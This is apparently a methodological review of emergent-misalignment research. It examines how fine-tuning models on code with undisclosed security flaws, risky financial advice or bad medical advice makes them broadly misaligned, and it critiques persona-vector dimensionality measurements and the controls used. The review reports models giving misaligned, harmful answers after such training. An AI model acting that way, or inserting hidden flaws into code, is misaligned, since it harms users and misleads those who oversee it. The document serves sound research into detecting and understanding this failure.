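The insecure-code dataset comes from Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. In each of its 6,000 examples, a user asks for ordinary programming help and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. The secure-code dataset is a matched set of coding answers without the flaws.

Costa and Vicente trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for the Qwen models in one pass over 6,000 examples, with a batch size of four (1,500 steps) and a learning rate that fell linearly from 2 × 10⁻⁴. Their managed training service does not let users set α or choose which matrices get adapters, so those settings were the service's defaults. Each model's secure variant, the control, was trained with the same settings as its insecure variant. The GPT models were also trained for one pass with a batch size of four,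 but with full-parameter training and a learning rate given only as twice an undisclosed default. Differences between the GPT and Qwen results may therefore be due to the training method.

Secure code controls for training on code, but it differs from insecure code in content as well as harmfulness. Betley and colleagues also used a stricter control, in which the answers contain the same vulnerable code but the user requests it for a security course. With this control, broad misalignment largely disappeared. Measuring the participation ratio after such training would show whether a loss of dimensions depends on the apparent intent or on the code itself. However, the control may not prevent misalignment in every model. In Nadaf's runs on Qwen2.5-14B, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for those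 trained on the insecure version.

Superficial differences between datasets can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. So if a benign control's answers differ from the harmful ones in length or format, the effect of that difference can be mistaken for an effect of the harmful content.

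### A lower participation ratio at the final layer

At the final layer of Qwen3-235B, the participation ratio of the 1,000 persona vectors was 10.5 percent lower after insecure-code training than in the base model. This drop was about 7.0 percentage points larger than the drop after secure-code training, which was therefore about 3.5 percent. In the earlier decomposition, the 3.5 percent drop is the estimated generic change, and the 7.0-point difference is the estimated objective-specific change. Comparing the insecure-code model only with the base model would have overstated the effect specific to insecure code by about half.

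The difference between the two fine-tunes averages only 0.52 points across layers. The final layer is far from typical, with a difference of 7.0 points. If all 94 layers count equally, the other 93 average about 0.45 points. The average may also combine layers in which the insecure model lost more dimensions than the secure one with layers in which it lost fewer.

The model uses the final layer's output directly to score the next token, so the final-layer vector at the end of a persona prompt depends heavily on how the model is about to begin its reply. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces certain final-layer dimensions with extreme values to a tendency to predict frequent words, and finds that most of them are not extreme in earlier layers. If fine-tuning made replies begin in fewer ways, it could lower the participation ratio at the final layer even though the model still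 distinguished the personas well in earlier layers. Comparing the three models' first-token probabilities would help test this explanation.

The participation ratio can also fall by 10.5 percent without any direction being lost. Suppose the personas have a variance of 10 along one axis and 1 along each of 40 others, which gives a ratio of 17.9. If the variance along the long axis rises by 11 percent and nothing else changes, the ratio falls to 16.0, a drop of 10.5 percent, although distances along that axis have grown by only about 5 percent. Nadaf reports a real case of the same ambiguity, in measurements of how steeply a model's loss rises along different directions in its weights. The participation ratio was 3.55 for eight directions derived from misaligned models and 7.12 for eight random ones. The first set's ratio was lower because a few of its values were very large, and when both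 sets were ranked by steepness, each of its directions was steeper than the random direction of the same rank.

Uniform shrinkage does not change the participation ratio either, so the measurement could have missed the loss of distance that the early version of the paper predicted. We cannot assume from the fall in participation ratio that the personas moved closer together, especially since persona vectors in some other misaligned models spread out.

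The number of personas is a smaller concern. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that small samples give participation ratios that are too low. Under simplifying assumptions, and when every coordinate of the vectors is available, the estimate from P samples is roughly

1 / PR(estimated) ≈ 1/P + 1/PR(true)

With 1,000 personas and a true ratio of 100, the estimate is about 91. A true fall of 10.5 percent would then appear as 9.6 percent. The bias therefore makes differences between models look slightly smaller, and it cannot explain why the insecure model had the lowest ratio.

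The number of training runs matters much more. Costa and Vicente trained each variant once, so their confidence intervals show how much the result might change with another list of 1,000 persona descriptions, but not with another random seed. If a new seed typically moves the participation ratio by 1 percent, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and a difference of 7.0 is very unlikely to be chance. If a new seed moves it by 5 percent, the standard deviation is about 7 points, and a difference of 7.0 could easily be chance.

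### Answers that spread apart

The behavioural results initially seem to support the opposite conclusion. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had introduced two measures in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, based on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 items rated from 0 to 5. A model answers each item ten times in each of 100 personas, at a sampling temperature of 0.1. Let μ be the mean and σ the standard deviation of the ten ratings for one persona and item. Robustness, R, is 1 divided by the average σ, as described earlier. Susceptibility, S, is the standard deviation of μ across personas, averaged over the items, so it is high when different personas give different answers.

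As noted earlier, R fell by an average of 75 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60 percent after secure code. S rose by an average of 70 percent after insecure code. The table gives the values for three of the models. Coherence is GPT-4o's rating, from 0 to 100, of answers to eight open-ended questions without a persona.

| Model | Variant | Susceptibility S | Robustness R | Coherence |
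|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | base | 0.79 | 9.75 | 99.5 |
| | secure | 0.72 | 5.56 | 98.4 |
| | insecure | 1.68 | 3.05 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | base | 0.82 | 14.48 | 99.2 |
| | secure | 0.66 | 6.70 | 95.5 |
| | insecure | 1.13 | 4.88 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | base | 0.90 | 20.75 | 98.8 |
| | secure | 0.91 | 4.68 | 45.6 |
| | insecure | 1.44 | 2.46 | 51.2 |

Fine-tuning on secure code left S unchanged in Qwen3 and lowered it in the GPT models, so training on code in general does not explain the rise after insecure code. Less repeatable answers do not explain it either. Random variation in the ten ratings inflates S, but the average σ in the insecure Qwen3 model is about 0.4, which accounts for only a few hundredths of the 1.44.

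Personas can give more varied answers while their vectors lose effective dimensions, because S measures how large the differences between personas are and the participation ratio measures how many independent ways they differ. Suppose half the personas answer 5 to every item and the other half answer 0. The standard deviation across personas is then 2.5 on every item, the largest possible on this scale, but the participation ratio of their answers is 1 because they differ in only one respect. A model whose personas differ moderately, and in different ways on questions of harm, loyalty and purity, has a lower S and more dimensions. Size and dimension can also move in opposite directions for vectors. In the example above with one long axis and 40 short ones, lengthening the long axis raised the total variance and lowered the participation ratio.

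GPT-4o's results on a questionnaire covering five moral foundations (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) fit this picture. After secure-code training, susceptibility fell by more than half on harm and fairness and rose on the other three foundations. After insecure-code training, it rose on all five, from 0.64–0.94 in the base model to 1.39–1.83. This pattern would appear if the personas had come to differ mainly in how high they rate everything, but also if susceptibility had risen independently on each foundation. The participation ratio of the table of mean answers, with 100 personas and 30 items, would distinguish the two explanations and can be computed without access to the model's weights.

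The explanation also has to connect vectors that Costa and Vicente recorded after a persona description with ratings they recorded after a questionnaire item. The vectors therefore do not come from the point at which the model chooses a rating. A longer main axis among the personas could plausibly lead to more extreme ratings, but this has not been shown.

Persona reweighting could produce the same combination of results. Moving every character equally towards a villainous archetype would leave the participation ratio unchanged, but insecure-code training may move some characters much further than others. The variance along that direction would then grow, which could lower the participation ratio and increase the differences between answers, even if the model could still represent every distinction it made before. The rise in S also doesn't clearly support collapse, because a model that could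 no longer tell characters apart might be expected to give more similar answers for all of them. Costa and Vicente interpret the rise as "dysregulated" differentiation, but a fall would have fitted the collapse hypothesis at least as well.

The paper has a better argument against the simplest form of reweighting, a straightforward switch to a toxic character. Without a persona, the base GPT-4o model scored 4.42 on harm and 1.83 on purity. When it played eight toxic characters, including a gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant, its average scores were 0.95 and 3.17. The insecure-code model, also without a persona, scored 4.20 and 4.52. It gives high ratings to nearly everything, while the toxic characters rate harm low. This difference counts against such a switch, although a habit of choosing high numbers would produce the same scores.

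### How much of the instability is generic

The loss of robustness is harder to interpret than the rise in susceptibility, because R is very sensitive to small changes in a model's preferences. Costa and colleagues give the probability of rating n at temperature T as

pₙ = exp(zₙ/T) / Σₘ exp(zₘ/T)

where zₙ is the model's score for that digit. At T = 0.1, small differences in score become large differences in probability. Suppose that only the ratings 3 and 4 are in play and that their scores differ by 1. The standard deviation of the answers is then about 0.007. If the difference shrinks to 0.5, the standard deviation rises to about 0.08, twelve times as much, and robustness for that item falls by 92 percent. Halving every difference in score has exactly the same effect on the ratings as raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.2. A fine-tune that merely made a model less decided between neighbouring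 digits could therefore cause a dramatic loss of robustness without damaging its grasp of the characters.

The share of the loss that counts as generic also depends on the scale. In Qwen3, R fell by 77 percent after training on secure code, the control, and by 88 percent after training on insecure code, so the control reproduces almost nine tenths of the fall. But the average standard deviation, which is 1/R, rose by 343 percent after secure code and by 744 percent after insecure code, so the control reproduces less than half of the rise. For GPT-4o, the shares are 62 percent using R and 34 percent using the standard deviation. The shares differ because R cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so two severe losses look similar in R even when one model's answers vary twice as much as the other's. Secure-code training clearly makes in-character answers less repeatable, but most of the instability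 is generic only when measured by the percentage change in R.

### The damaged control

The most serious problem with the geometric result is that the secure-code model is a poor benign control. A benign control is supposed to represent what ordinary fine-tuning does to a model, but this one can barely answer open-ended questions. Its coherence fell from 98.8 to 45.6. The insecure model scored 51.2, and the standard errors are nearly 3 points each, so the two fine-tunes are about equally incoherent.

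The direction of this bias is hard to predict. If the damage lowered the participation ratio, an undamaged control would have lost less than 3.5 percent, and the insecure model's excess loss would be larger than 7.0 points. If the damage raised the ratio, perhaps by adding irregular variation along many directions, an undamaged control would have lost more. The insecure model probably suffered similar damage, which may have changed its ratio too. Still, incoherence alone is unlikely to explain why the insecure model lost more dimensions than an equally incoherent control.

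The LoRA recipe may have caused the severe damage to Qwen3's secure-code control. Secure code did little harm to the coherence of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so training on this kind of data does not always damage a model. The early version of the paper also included DeepSeek-V3.1, trained with the same LoRA recipe as Qwen3, and its coherence fell from 96.0 to 28.1 after secure code and to 7.4 after insecure code. The learning rate is one possible cause. Rao and colleagues trained their own rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-14B at a rate of 10⁻⁵, a twentieth of the rate used for Qwen3, although the unknown value of α makes the two hard to compare. Repeating the Qwen3 runs at several lower rates would show whether the damage disappears and whether the difference in participation ratio remains.

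Costa and Vicente also use a control based on medical advice, which addresses the objection that the effects are specific to training on code. Medical advice is also useful because it can induce misalignment more strongly than insecure code. In the Qwen2.5 experiments in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave broadly misaligned answers about 21 percent of the time, while the model with full-parameter training on insecure code almost never did. The medical answers also need to be matched for length and style.

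Two further checks test whether the fine-tuned models had simply lost general knowledge or competence: MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and a lookup task. These checks cannot validate the Qwen3 control, because a model may choose the right option on a multiple-choice test and still write incoherent answers to open questions.

The current version of the paper excludes DeepSeek-V3.1 because its secure-code control was damaged. In the early version, DeepSeek showed almost no effect specific to insecure code. S rose by 11 percent after insecure code and 6 percent after secure code, while R fell by 35 and 36 percent. A damaged control is a sensible reason to exclude a model, but it applies to Qwen3-235B too, whose secure-code control lost more than half of its coherence. Excluding Qwen3 would leave the behavioural results for the GPT models intact but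 remove all measurement of persona dimensions.

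## Misaligned and control models whose persona vectors spread out

A small 2026 study found the opposite effect in several smaller models. Their persona vectors varied along more directions after narrow fine-tuning, in both the misaligned models and the controls. The researchers call their results preliminary, but one of their controls stayed coherent, unlike the secure-code version of Qwen3-235B.

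### Models, roles and controls

The researchers wanted to distinguish two ways narrow training could make a model broadly harmful: what they call persona corruption, in which every role the model can play gets worse, and role miscasting, in which a bad character takes over in more situations than before. They looked for corruption in movements shared by all persona vectors, and for miscasting in movements of the assistant's vector relative to those of the other roles.

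The models come from earlier work on emergent misalignment, with three to five fine-tunes per family. The families include Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Only Gemma had full-parameter training, so any peculiarity in its results could come from the training method rather than the model family. This is plausible because *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 depends on the training method.

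In each family, the original model and its fine-tunes shared between 48 and 200 roles. Every model wrote its own answers in each role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get one vector per role and layer. The procedure is close to that of Lu and colleagues.

The two controls were narrow fine-tunes that did not become misaligned. One remained aligned and coherent, while the other was incoherent because of a mismatch in prompt format. Two controls cannot cover all the families, and only the coherent one represents what harmless training does to a working model.

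### More dimensions in every fine-tuned model

The participation ratio, effective rank and intrinsic dimension of the persona vectors rose in every fine-tuned model, including the controls. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many coordinates are needed to locate points that may lie on a curved surface. The generic change from the earlier decomposition, m(C) − m(B), is therefore positive here, whereas it was slightly negative in Qwen3-235B.

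The result shows only the direction of the change. It does not show whether harmful training added more dimensions than harmless training, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of the change is specific to the training objective.

The researchers describe the set of personas as expanding, but all three of their measures count directions rather than measure spread. In their plots, some clouds of persona vectors seem to grow and others to shrink. The plots may also misrepresent spread, because they show only the leading principal components of the original model. Those components account for about 40 percent of the original variance in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 85 percent in Gemma-3-12B. If training made personas vary less along the plotted directions and more along others, the cloud would appear to shrink even if the total variance stayed the same. Reporting the total variance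 before and after training would show whether the personas moved apart.

### One shift shared by all the roles

Most of the movement was the same for every role. Let dᵢ be the drift of role i, its vector after fine-tuning minus its vector before, and let d̄ be the mean drift over n roles. The share of the movement that the mean accounts for is

n‖d̄‖² / Σᵢ ‖dᵢ‖²

If 100 roles drifted by equal distances in independent random directions, the shared shift would make up about 1 percent of the total. In the fine-tuned models it made up most of the total, and no role moved against the mean direction. The aligned control shifted too, so the researchers accept that a shared shift alone is not evidence of corruption.

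A shared shift does not change the differences between personas, so the extra dimensions must come from what remains after subtracting that shift. The leading principal component of this remainder carried 17 to 54 percent of its energy (the sum of squared lengths), compared with 1 to 3 percent under a matched null. Roles therefore differed systematically in how they moved along one further line. The researchers think any sign of miscasting must lie in this remainder.

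The persona vectors come from different texts before and after training, so a shared change in writing style could produce a shared shift. Other experiments show that a change in the weights can also produce a shared shift when the text stays the same. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 narrow fine-tunes of seven models, including misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers fed 10,000 unrelated texts through each fine-tuned model and its original, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they decoded this average into words, the words related to the subject of the training. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks" and "investments".

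Studies of single adapters provide similar evidence. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 adapters on one layer of Gemma 3 12B. They recorded the vector an adapter added at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter pushed activations along a single line even on unrelated text. Adapters on many layers may not behave this simply.

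Some shift may appear after any narrow fine-tune, but its direction carries information about the training data, so the shift is not entirely generic. In the persona study, fine-tunes with similar weight changes also had similar shifts. Nadaf found a direction that independently trained misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B shared with a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 under a null. In *Narrow Finetuning*, adding ordinary pre-training text to the fine-tuning data mostly removed the average difference. The shift may therefore come from training on uniform data, and a fine-tune on varied conversations might show little of it.

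### The assistant's extra movement

Misalignment tracked how much further the assistant moved than the other roles. Lu and colleagues had defined an assistant axis, which runs from the mean of the role vectors to the vector of the model's default character. The new study measured each role's drift along the original model's axis and subtracted the median drift of all roles:

excessᵢ = dᵢ·a − medianⱼ(dⱼ·a)

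where a is the direction of the axis. Suppose that a typical role slides 2 units away from the assistant end and the assistant itself slides 5. The assistant's excess is then −3. Adding the same shift to every role changes all the drifts by the same amount, so the excess does not change.

Within every family, models with a more negative assistant excess gave misaligned answers more often, and the models that were not misaligned had the least detached assistants. The vector for the model's default behaviour, without a role, gave nearly the same result, and its excess correlated at 0.96 with the assistant's.

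The choice of roles made little difference. When the researchers recomputed the excess for 1,000 random halves of the role list, the values typically moved by about a tenth of the size of the effect, and the relation with misalignment kept its sign in 99.9 percent of the halves. Using the mean instead of the median also hardly changed the values.

The small number of models is a much greater weakness. Because each family had so few fine-tunes, the researchers used permutation tests rather than rely on textbook p-values. A permutation test shuffles the misalignment rates among the models and counts how often the shuffled rates give a relation at least as strong as the real one. Three models have only six possible orders, so even a perfect ranking has a one-sided p-value of 1/6, or 0.17. With four models the minimum is 1/24, and with five it is 1/120. Only the Qwen family had enough models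 to reach significance. The researchers also compared misalignment with a range of geometric measures at five depths, and no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Adding more models would not fix another problem with the correlation. A model that gives harmful advice as an assistant also writes harmful text in the answers that its assistant vector comes from. The misalignment rate and the assistant excess could both reflect this change in writing, so we may learn little from the correlation about the network beyond its outputs.

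Interventions on the activations provide some causal evidence, more about the shared shift than about the excess. Steering against the shared shift lowered misalignment across the Qwen family but not in Llama, where the shift did not line up with the difference between aligned and misaligned activations. Steering against the excess of the default character also lowered misalignment, but by less.

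Two other measures were less useful as signs of misalignment. The angle between the original and fine-tuned assistant axes was smallest for the aligned control, but it was as large for the incoherent control as for the misaligned models, so it may detect many kinds of damage. The average misalignment rate across the separate roles did not correlate significantly with the model's overall rate, which fits poorly with the idea that training corrupts all roles together. The role-play instructions complicate this comparison because they add context that may affect each fine-tuned model differently. The researchers conclude that their measurements may not distinguish corruption from miscasting.

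### Prompt tokens and generated answers

The studies with opposite results differ in almost every part of the method.

| | Qwen3-235B | Smaller families |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the vectors | Last token of a one-sentence prompt | Average over the model's own role-play answers |
| Personas | 1,000 descriptions | 48 to 200 roles per family |
| Training data | Insecure or secure code | Several narrow datasets |
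| Training method | LoRA | LoRA, except full-parameter training for Gemma |
| Layers | All 94; clearest effect near the end | All extracted; assistant excess read at 70 percent of depth |
| Participation ratio in misaligned models | Fell | Rose |
| Participation ratio in controls | Fell slightly | Rose |

The difference in layer alone could explain part of the disagreement. The fall Costa and Vicente found was clearest in Qwen3's final layers, well beyond 70 percent of its depth (around layer 66). The number of roles is a less likely explanation, because the list of roles was the same before and after training in each family, and the small-sample bias described earlier makes a real rise look smaller.

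The most serious confound, noted earlier for generated text, is that a change in writing style alters the persona vectors even if the network's geometry is intact, and this effect could be large. Lu and colleagues found that the principal components of persona space accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variance in three models' activations during ordinary chat answers. They suggest that much of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the answer, so a change in writing style could move the average activations along many directions that have little to do with character.

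A change in how a model writes could raise or lower the dimensionality of its persona vectors. DeepSeek-V3.1 is an extreme case, since both of the fine-tunes that Costa and Vicente excluded answered most open questions with code. If a model answered in code for some roles and in prose for others, the difference between code and prose would add a direction of variation among its personas. If it answered in code for every role, the persona vectors would probably move closer together.

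Less consistent writing could also raise dimensionality through sampling noise. Each persona vector is an average over a limited number of answers, so it contains random error. In the earlier worked example, the eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a participation ratio of 3.33. If the error adds a variance of 0.05 along each of 100 directions, including the original four, the ratio rises to 7.2. If fine-tuning doubles the variance of the answers or halves the number that are usable, the added variance becomes 0.10 and the ratio rises to 12.1, even though the underlying geometry of the personas is unchanged. This noise would affect both misaligned models and controls, particularly an incoherent control.

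Using the activation vector at the last prompt token avoids these problems, but at the final layer this vector depends heavily on how the reply will begin. Dimensionality could therefore fall there but rise over whole answers in the same model.

Evidence also suggests that fine-tuning barely changes how personality traits are arranged in these models. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped traits from psychological scales, and tendencies such as sycophancy, in aligned models and their misaligned fine-tunes, and found the geometry "highly stable". Trait vectors taken from an original model also controlled misalignment in its fine-tunes without any adjustment. This stability makes a drastic reorganisation less likely, but it is compatible with either a modest rise or a modest fall in the number of effective directions.

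### The same answers through every model

The most informative re-analysis would feed one fixed set of role-play answers through each original model and all its fine-tunes. The original model's answers already exist, so this requires no new training and no new generation. Write PR(W, T) for the participation ratio of the persona vectors when a model with weights W reads the texts T. With B for the original model and F for the fine-tune, the measured change splits into two parts:

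PR(F, T_F) − PR(B, T_B) = [PR(F, T_B) − PR(B, T_B)] + [PR(F, T_F) − PR(F, T_B)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new weights on unchanged text, and the second is the effect of the new text on the fine-tuned model. The first bracket should be near zero if the rise came from different or noisier answers, but should account for most of the rise if fine-tuning made the network represent personas along more directions.

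Lu and colleagues' fixed-text comparison of the two Gemma 2 27B models shows that this is practical. For every role, the two models' vectors had a cosine above 0.99. That number may exaggerate the agreement, because all role vectors could share a large common component. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by 14 percent of their length, which could be a large part of the distance between two personas. The first three principal components, which exclude the common component, had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the models.

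The same pass through the models could record the last token before each answer. If the participation ratio fell at that token but rose over the fixed answers, token position would explain much of the disagreement with Qwen3-235B. If it rose at both, the cause would have to be the training data, the models, the role lists or the layers.

A fine-tuned model might never generate the original model's answers, and processing unlikely text may itself produce unusual activations. Running the fine-tuned model's answers through both models would test this. If the new weights raised the participation ratio on both sets of answers, unfamiliar text could not be the whole cause.

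## Training stages and effective rank on general text

The persona and concept studies use texts designed to bring out one kind of difference. Other researchers run general text through a model and measure its effective rank, a count of the directions along which its representations vary. Some have done this after each stage of post-training, which turns a pre-trained model into a chat or reasoning model. In one such study, SFT raised effective rank, but in another, every stage in a chain of SFT stages lowered it.

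### Tülu 3.1: a rise under SFT and DPO, a fall under RLVR

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, ran 15,000 passages from FineWeb, a collection of web text, through saved checkpoints of several open models. They took the final-layer vector at the last token of each passage and computed effective rank with the entropy formula given earlier. They also fitted a power law to the eigenvalues:

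λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

A larger α means that variance falls off faster from one direction to the next, which lowers effective rank.

Li and colleagues' main post-training results come from Tülu 3.1 8B, a chat model trained from the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT, rose again during DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. They plot the ranks without giving the values, so the evidence is mainly about the direction of each change. They mention no adapters for these runs, so the training presumably updated all the weights. Each stage is a single training run, and the error bars show only how much the results vary between subsets of the text.

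Li and colleagues explain the rise under DPO by its similarity to contrastive learning, in which a model learns to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. Let r be β times the logarithm of how much more probable an answer is under the trained model than under the starting model. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the DPO loss is

−log σ(r_w − r_l) = −log [ exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) ]

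where σ is the logistic function. The right-hand side is a standard contrastive loss with one negative example. Contrastive training of vision models tends to raise effective rank, and DPO also widened the angle between sound and harmful answers in Puri and Prakash's runs. The analogy is incomplete, though, because contrastive losses in vision usually act on the vectors themselves, while DPO acts on the probabilities of answers.

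The fall in effective rank under RLVR is compatible with Elcock and colleagues' finding that concept distances barely changed, because those distances give no information about dimensionality.

### Robustness and the diversity of answers

Li and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions after SFT help a model memorise its training examples and make it less robust on other kinds of data. To test this, they took checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B from different points in pre-training and fine-tuned them on Anthropic-HH, a set of about 161,000 conversations. They list five random seeds for these runs. Checkpoints with more pre-training reached a lower loss on held-out Anthropic-HH data but a higher loss on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions and answers. They also fine-tuned checkpoints on AlpacaFarm and had a language model compare their answers with those of the Anthropic-HH versions. The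 Anthropic-HH versions' share of wins fell from 14 to 9 percent with more pre-training.

This experiment varied the length of pre-training, not the rise in rank during SFT. Later checkpoints had a higher rank before fine-tuning, but they had also seen more text. The results suggest that longer pre-training makes a model more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. Whether rank plays any role in this sensitivity remains open, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

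For RLVR, they measured the diversity of answers through pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. They sampled N = 512 answers to each problem in AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems. If c of those answers are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A problem with only 2 correct answers among the 512 has a pass@16 of 0.06 and a pass@256 of 0.75. A high pass@256 therefore requires only that a model solves a problem occasionally.

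After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model scored higher than its post-DPO starting point at pass@16 but lower at pass@256. It had apparently become more reliable on problems it could already solve fairly often, and had lost some rare solutions. Li and colleagues believe the fall in rank helps explain this. But many other things changed during the same training, and rank on web text may have little to do with the variety of a model's solutions to mathematics problems.

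### The same loss can raise or lower rank

Rank rises and falls during pre-training even though the objective is always next-token prediction, which is a good reason not to attribute a change in rank to the objective. Li and colleagues found that rank drops sharply while the learning rate warms up, then grows two- to threefold, then falls again. They saw this in the Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in OLMo-2 1B and 7B. In OLMo-2 7B, rank went through further rises and falls late in pre-training. Next-token prediction could therefore seem to increase or reduce rank, depending on which two checkpoints a researcher compared.

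They reproduced the three phases in a much simpler model, with a linear map from inputs to features and a linear classifier on top. Gradient descent first separates the frequent classes. The feature space then expands as the model grows more confident about them. When the rare classes begin to separate, there are too few dimensions for each to have its own, so the model reuses directions that are already strong, and variance concentrates there. All three phases appeared only when some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than classes. If either condition was missing, rank rose and levelled off. Language models meet both conditions, since word frequencies are very uneven and the vocabulary is far larger than the number of feature dimensions. The toy model is trained from scratch, so it does not predict what SFT does to a trained network. It does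 show that, in this simple setting, the same loss affects rank differently depending on the data and the point in training.

Across pre-training checkpoints, higher rank went with lower accuracy on the SciQ science questions in all six models tested, with correlation coefficients from −0.62 to −0.89. Rank and accuracy both change with the amount of training, so this does not show that a low rank improves accuracy.

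### A chain of LoRA stages

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in four consecutive SFT stages, on general instructions, mathematics, code and then safety. They used rank-16 LoRA with a scaling constant of α = 32 (this α is not the exponent above). After the safety stage, they added a short refresh stage on general instructions. A normalised effective rank of 1 would mean equal variance in every dimension. The last column gives each checkpoint's score after a small, fixed amount of further training on a task not used in any earlier stage.

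| Checkpoint | Normalised effective rank | Change | Relative change | Score on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.74 | | | 71.0 |
| General SFT | 0.71 | −0.03 | −4% | 69.4 |
| Mathematics SFT | 0.66 | −0.05 | −7% | 66.8 |
| Code SFT | 0.63 | −0.03 | −5% | 64.9 |
| Safety SFT | 0.58 | −0.05 | −8% | 60.7 |
| General refresh | 0.64 | +0.06 | +10% | 65.2 |

Up to the safety stage, accumulated training explains the table about as well as four different objectives would, so the reported drops don't establish that mathematics and safety training compress representations more than general and code training. If each of the four stages lowered the rank by 0.04 regardless of its data, the values would be 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.58, which differ from the reported ones by at most 0.01. Rounding accounts for much of that difference, since a reported drop of 0.03 could be anything between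 0.02 and 0.04, and one of 0.05 anything between 0.04 and 0.06.

Each stage also started from the model the previous stage produced, so the safety stage changed a model that had already been trained on mathematics and code, while the general stage changed the original model. Their effects could differ for that reason alone.

The refresh stage provides the best evidence that the effect of general SFT on rank in this chain depends on the starting point. General instruction data lowered the rank by 0.03 as the first stage and raised it by 0.06 as the last, even though the refresh used only a small fraction of the original token budget. This recovery rules out the simplest account of accumulation, in which any further training lowers rank. The refresh may have largely undone the effects of the safety stage, since similarity to the base model (measured by CKA) also rose, from 0.72 to 0.78.

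The order of the stages also makes the Tülu results harder to interpret, because RLVR came after two stages that had raised the rank. Some of the fall during RLVR could be a reversal of those rises. Applying RLVR directly to the SFT checkpoint or the base model would show whether it lowers rank from other starting points.

Liu and colleagues recognise the problem and plan to compare mathematics before code with code before mathematics. A figure in their appendix compares stage orders, but they report no numerical result. They could also have trained four chains in which each of the four objectives occupied each position once. Averaging over those chains would separate the effects of position and objective if the effects were additive. They would need more chains if a stage's effect depended on which stage came before it, as the refresh result suggests it might.

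### Checks without reported results

Liu and colleagues describe several checks that would address these doubts. They propose comparing each objective with general SFT on the same number of tokens, which would separate the effect of the data from that of further training. They also describe probes with shuffled labels, no-op adapters given a matched number of tokens, and a full-parameter run on a 1-billion-parameter model to test whether low-rank adapters cause the effect. The tables, figure captions and discussion, in both the main text and the appendix, report no results for any of these checks. The generic share of each drop in the table is therefore unknown and could be 100%.

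According to a caption in the paper's appendix, collapse grows as a stage uses more tokens, and gains on the target task level off before the harm to later learning does. Even if every stage used the same number of tokens, later checkpoints would still have had more training in total.

The tables give no uncertainty intervals. The researchers planned three seeds for the core runs on the smallest models, and one figure shows trajectories for individual seeds, but it is unclear whether the values in the table for this chain are averages or come from one run. Without knowing how much results vary between seeds, we can't tell whether the difference between a drop of 0.05 and one of 0.03 is noise.

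Some of the results are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. According to the text, the target score improves at every stage, but the table shows it falling from 67.5 after mathematics to 66.9 after code. The paper defines adapter overlap as the similarity between the updates of two stages, yet gives a value of 0.24 for general SFT, which has no earlier stage to overlap with. This value could be an average over later stages, but the paper does not explain it.

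Liu and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that a loss of rank predicts difficulty in learning new tasks. In the table above, rank and the new-task score have a correlation of 0.99, but this comes from only six checkpoints of a single chain. Cosine similarity, output entropy and adapter overlap all change almost in step with rank, so it is impossible to tell from these checkpoints which of the four, if any, makes later learning harder.

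The paper's best evidence for an effect of the objective is in another table, which gives a collapse index combining changes in rank, participation ratio, cosine similarity, variance in the top directions and adapter overlap. In all four models in the table, the index is highest for safety data, followed by long reasoning traces, mathematics and code (0.50, 0.45, 0.39 and 0.34 in Qwen2.5-1.5B). Such a consistent order would be unlikely if the type of data made no difference. But the paper does not state whether the models started from the same point before each type of training, and the index does not isolate effective rank.

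### Comparing the two sets of ranks

Both studies use the same formula, so their ranks should be comparable as shares of model width. Qwen2.5-1.5B has vectors with 1,536 entries, so the fall from 0.74 to 0.58 is from about 1,140 effective dimensions to 890. Li and colleagues give no ranks for the stages of Tülu, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, so we can't calculate a matching figure.

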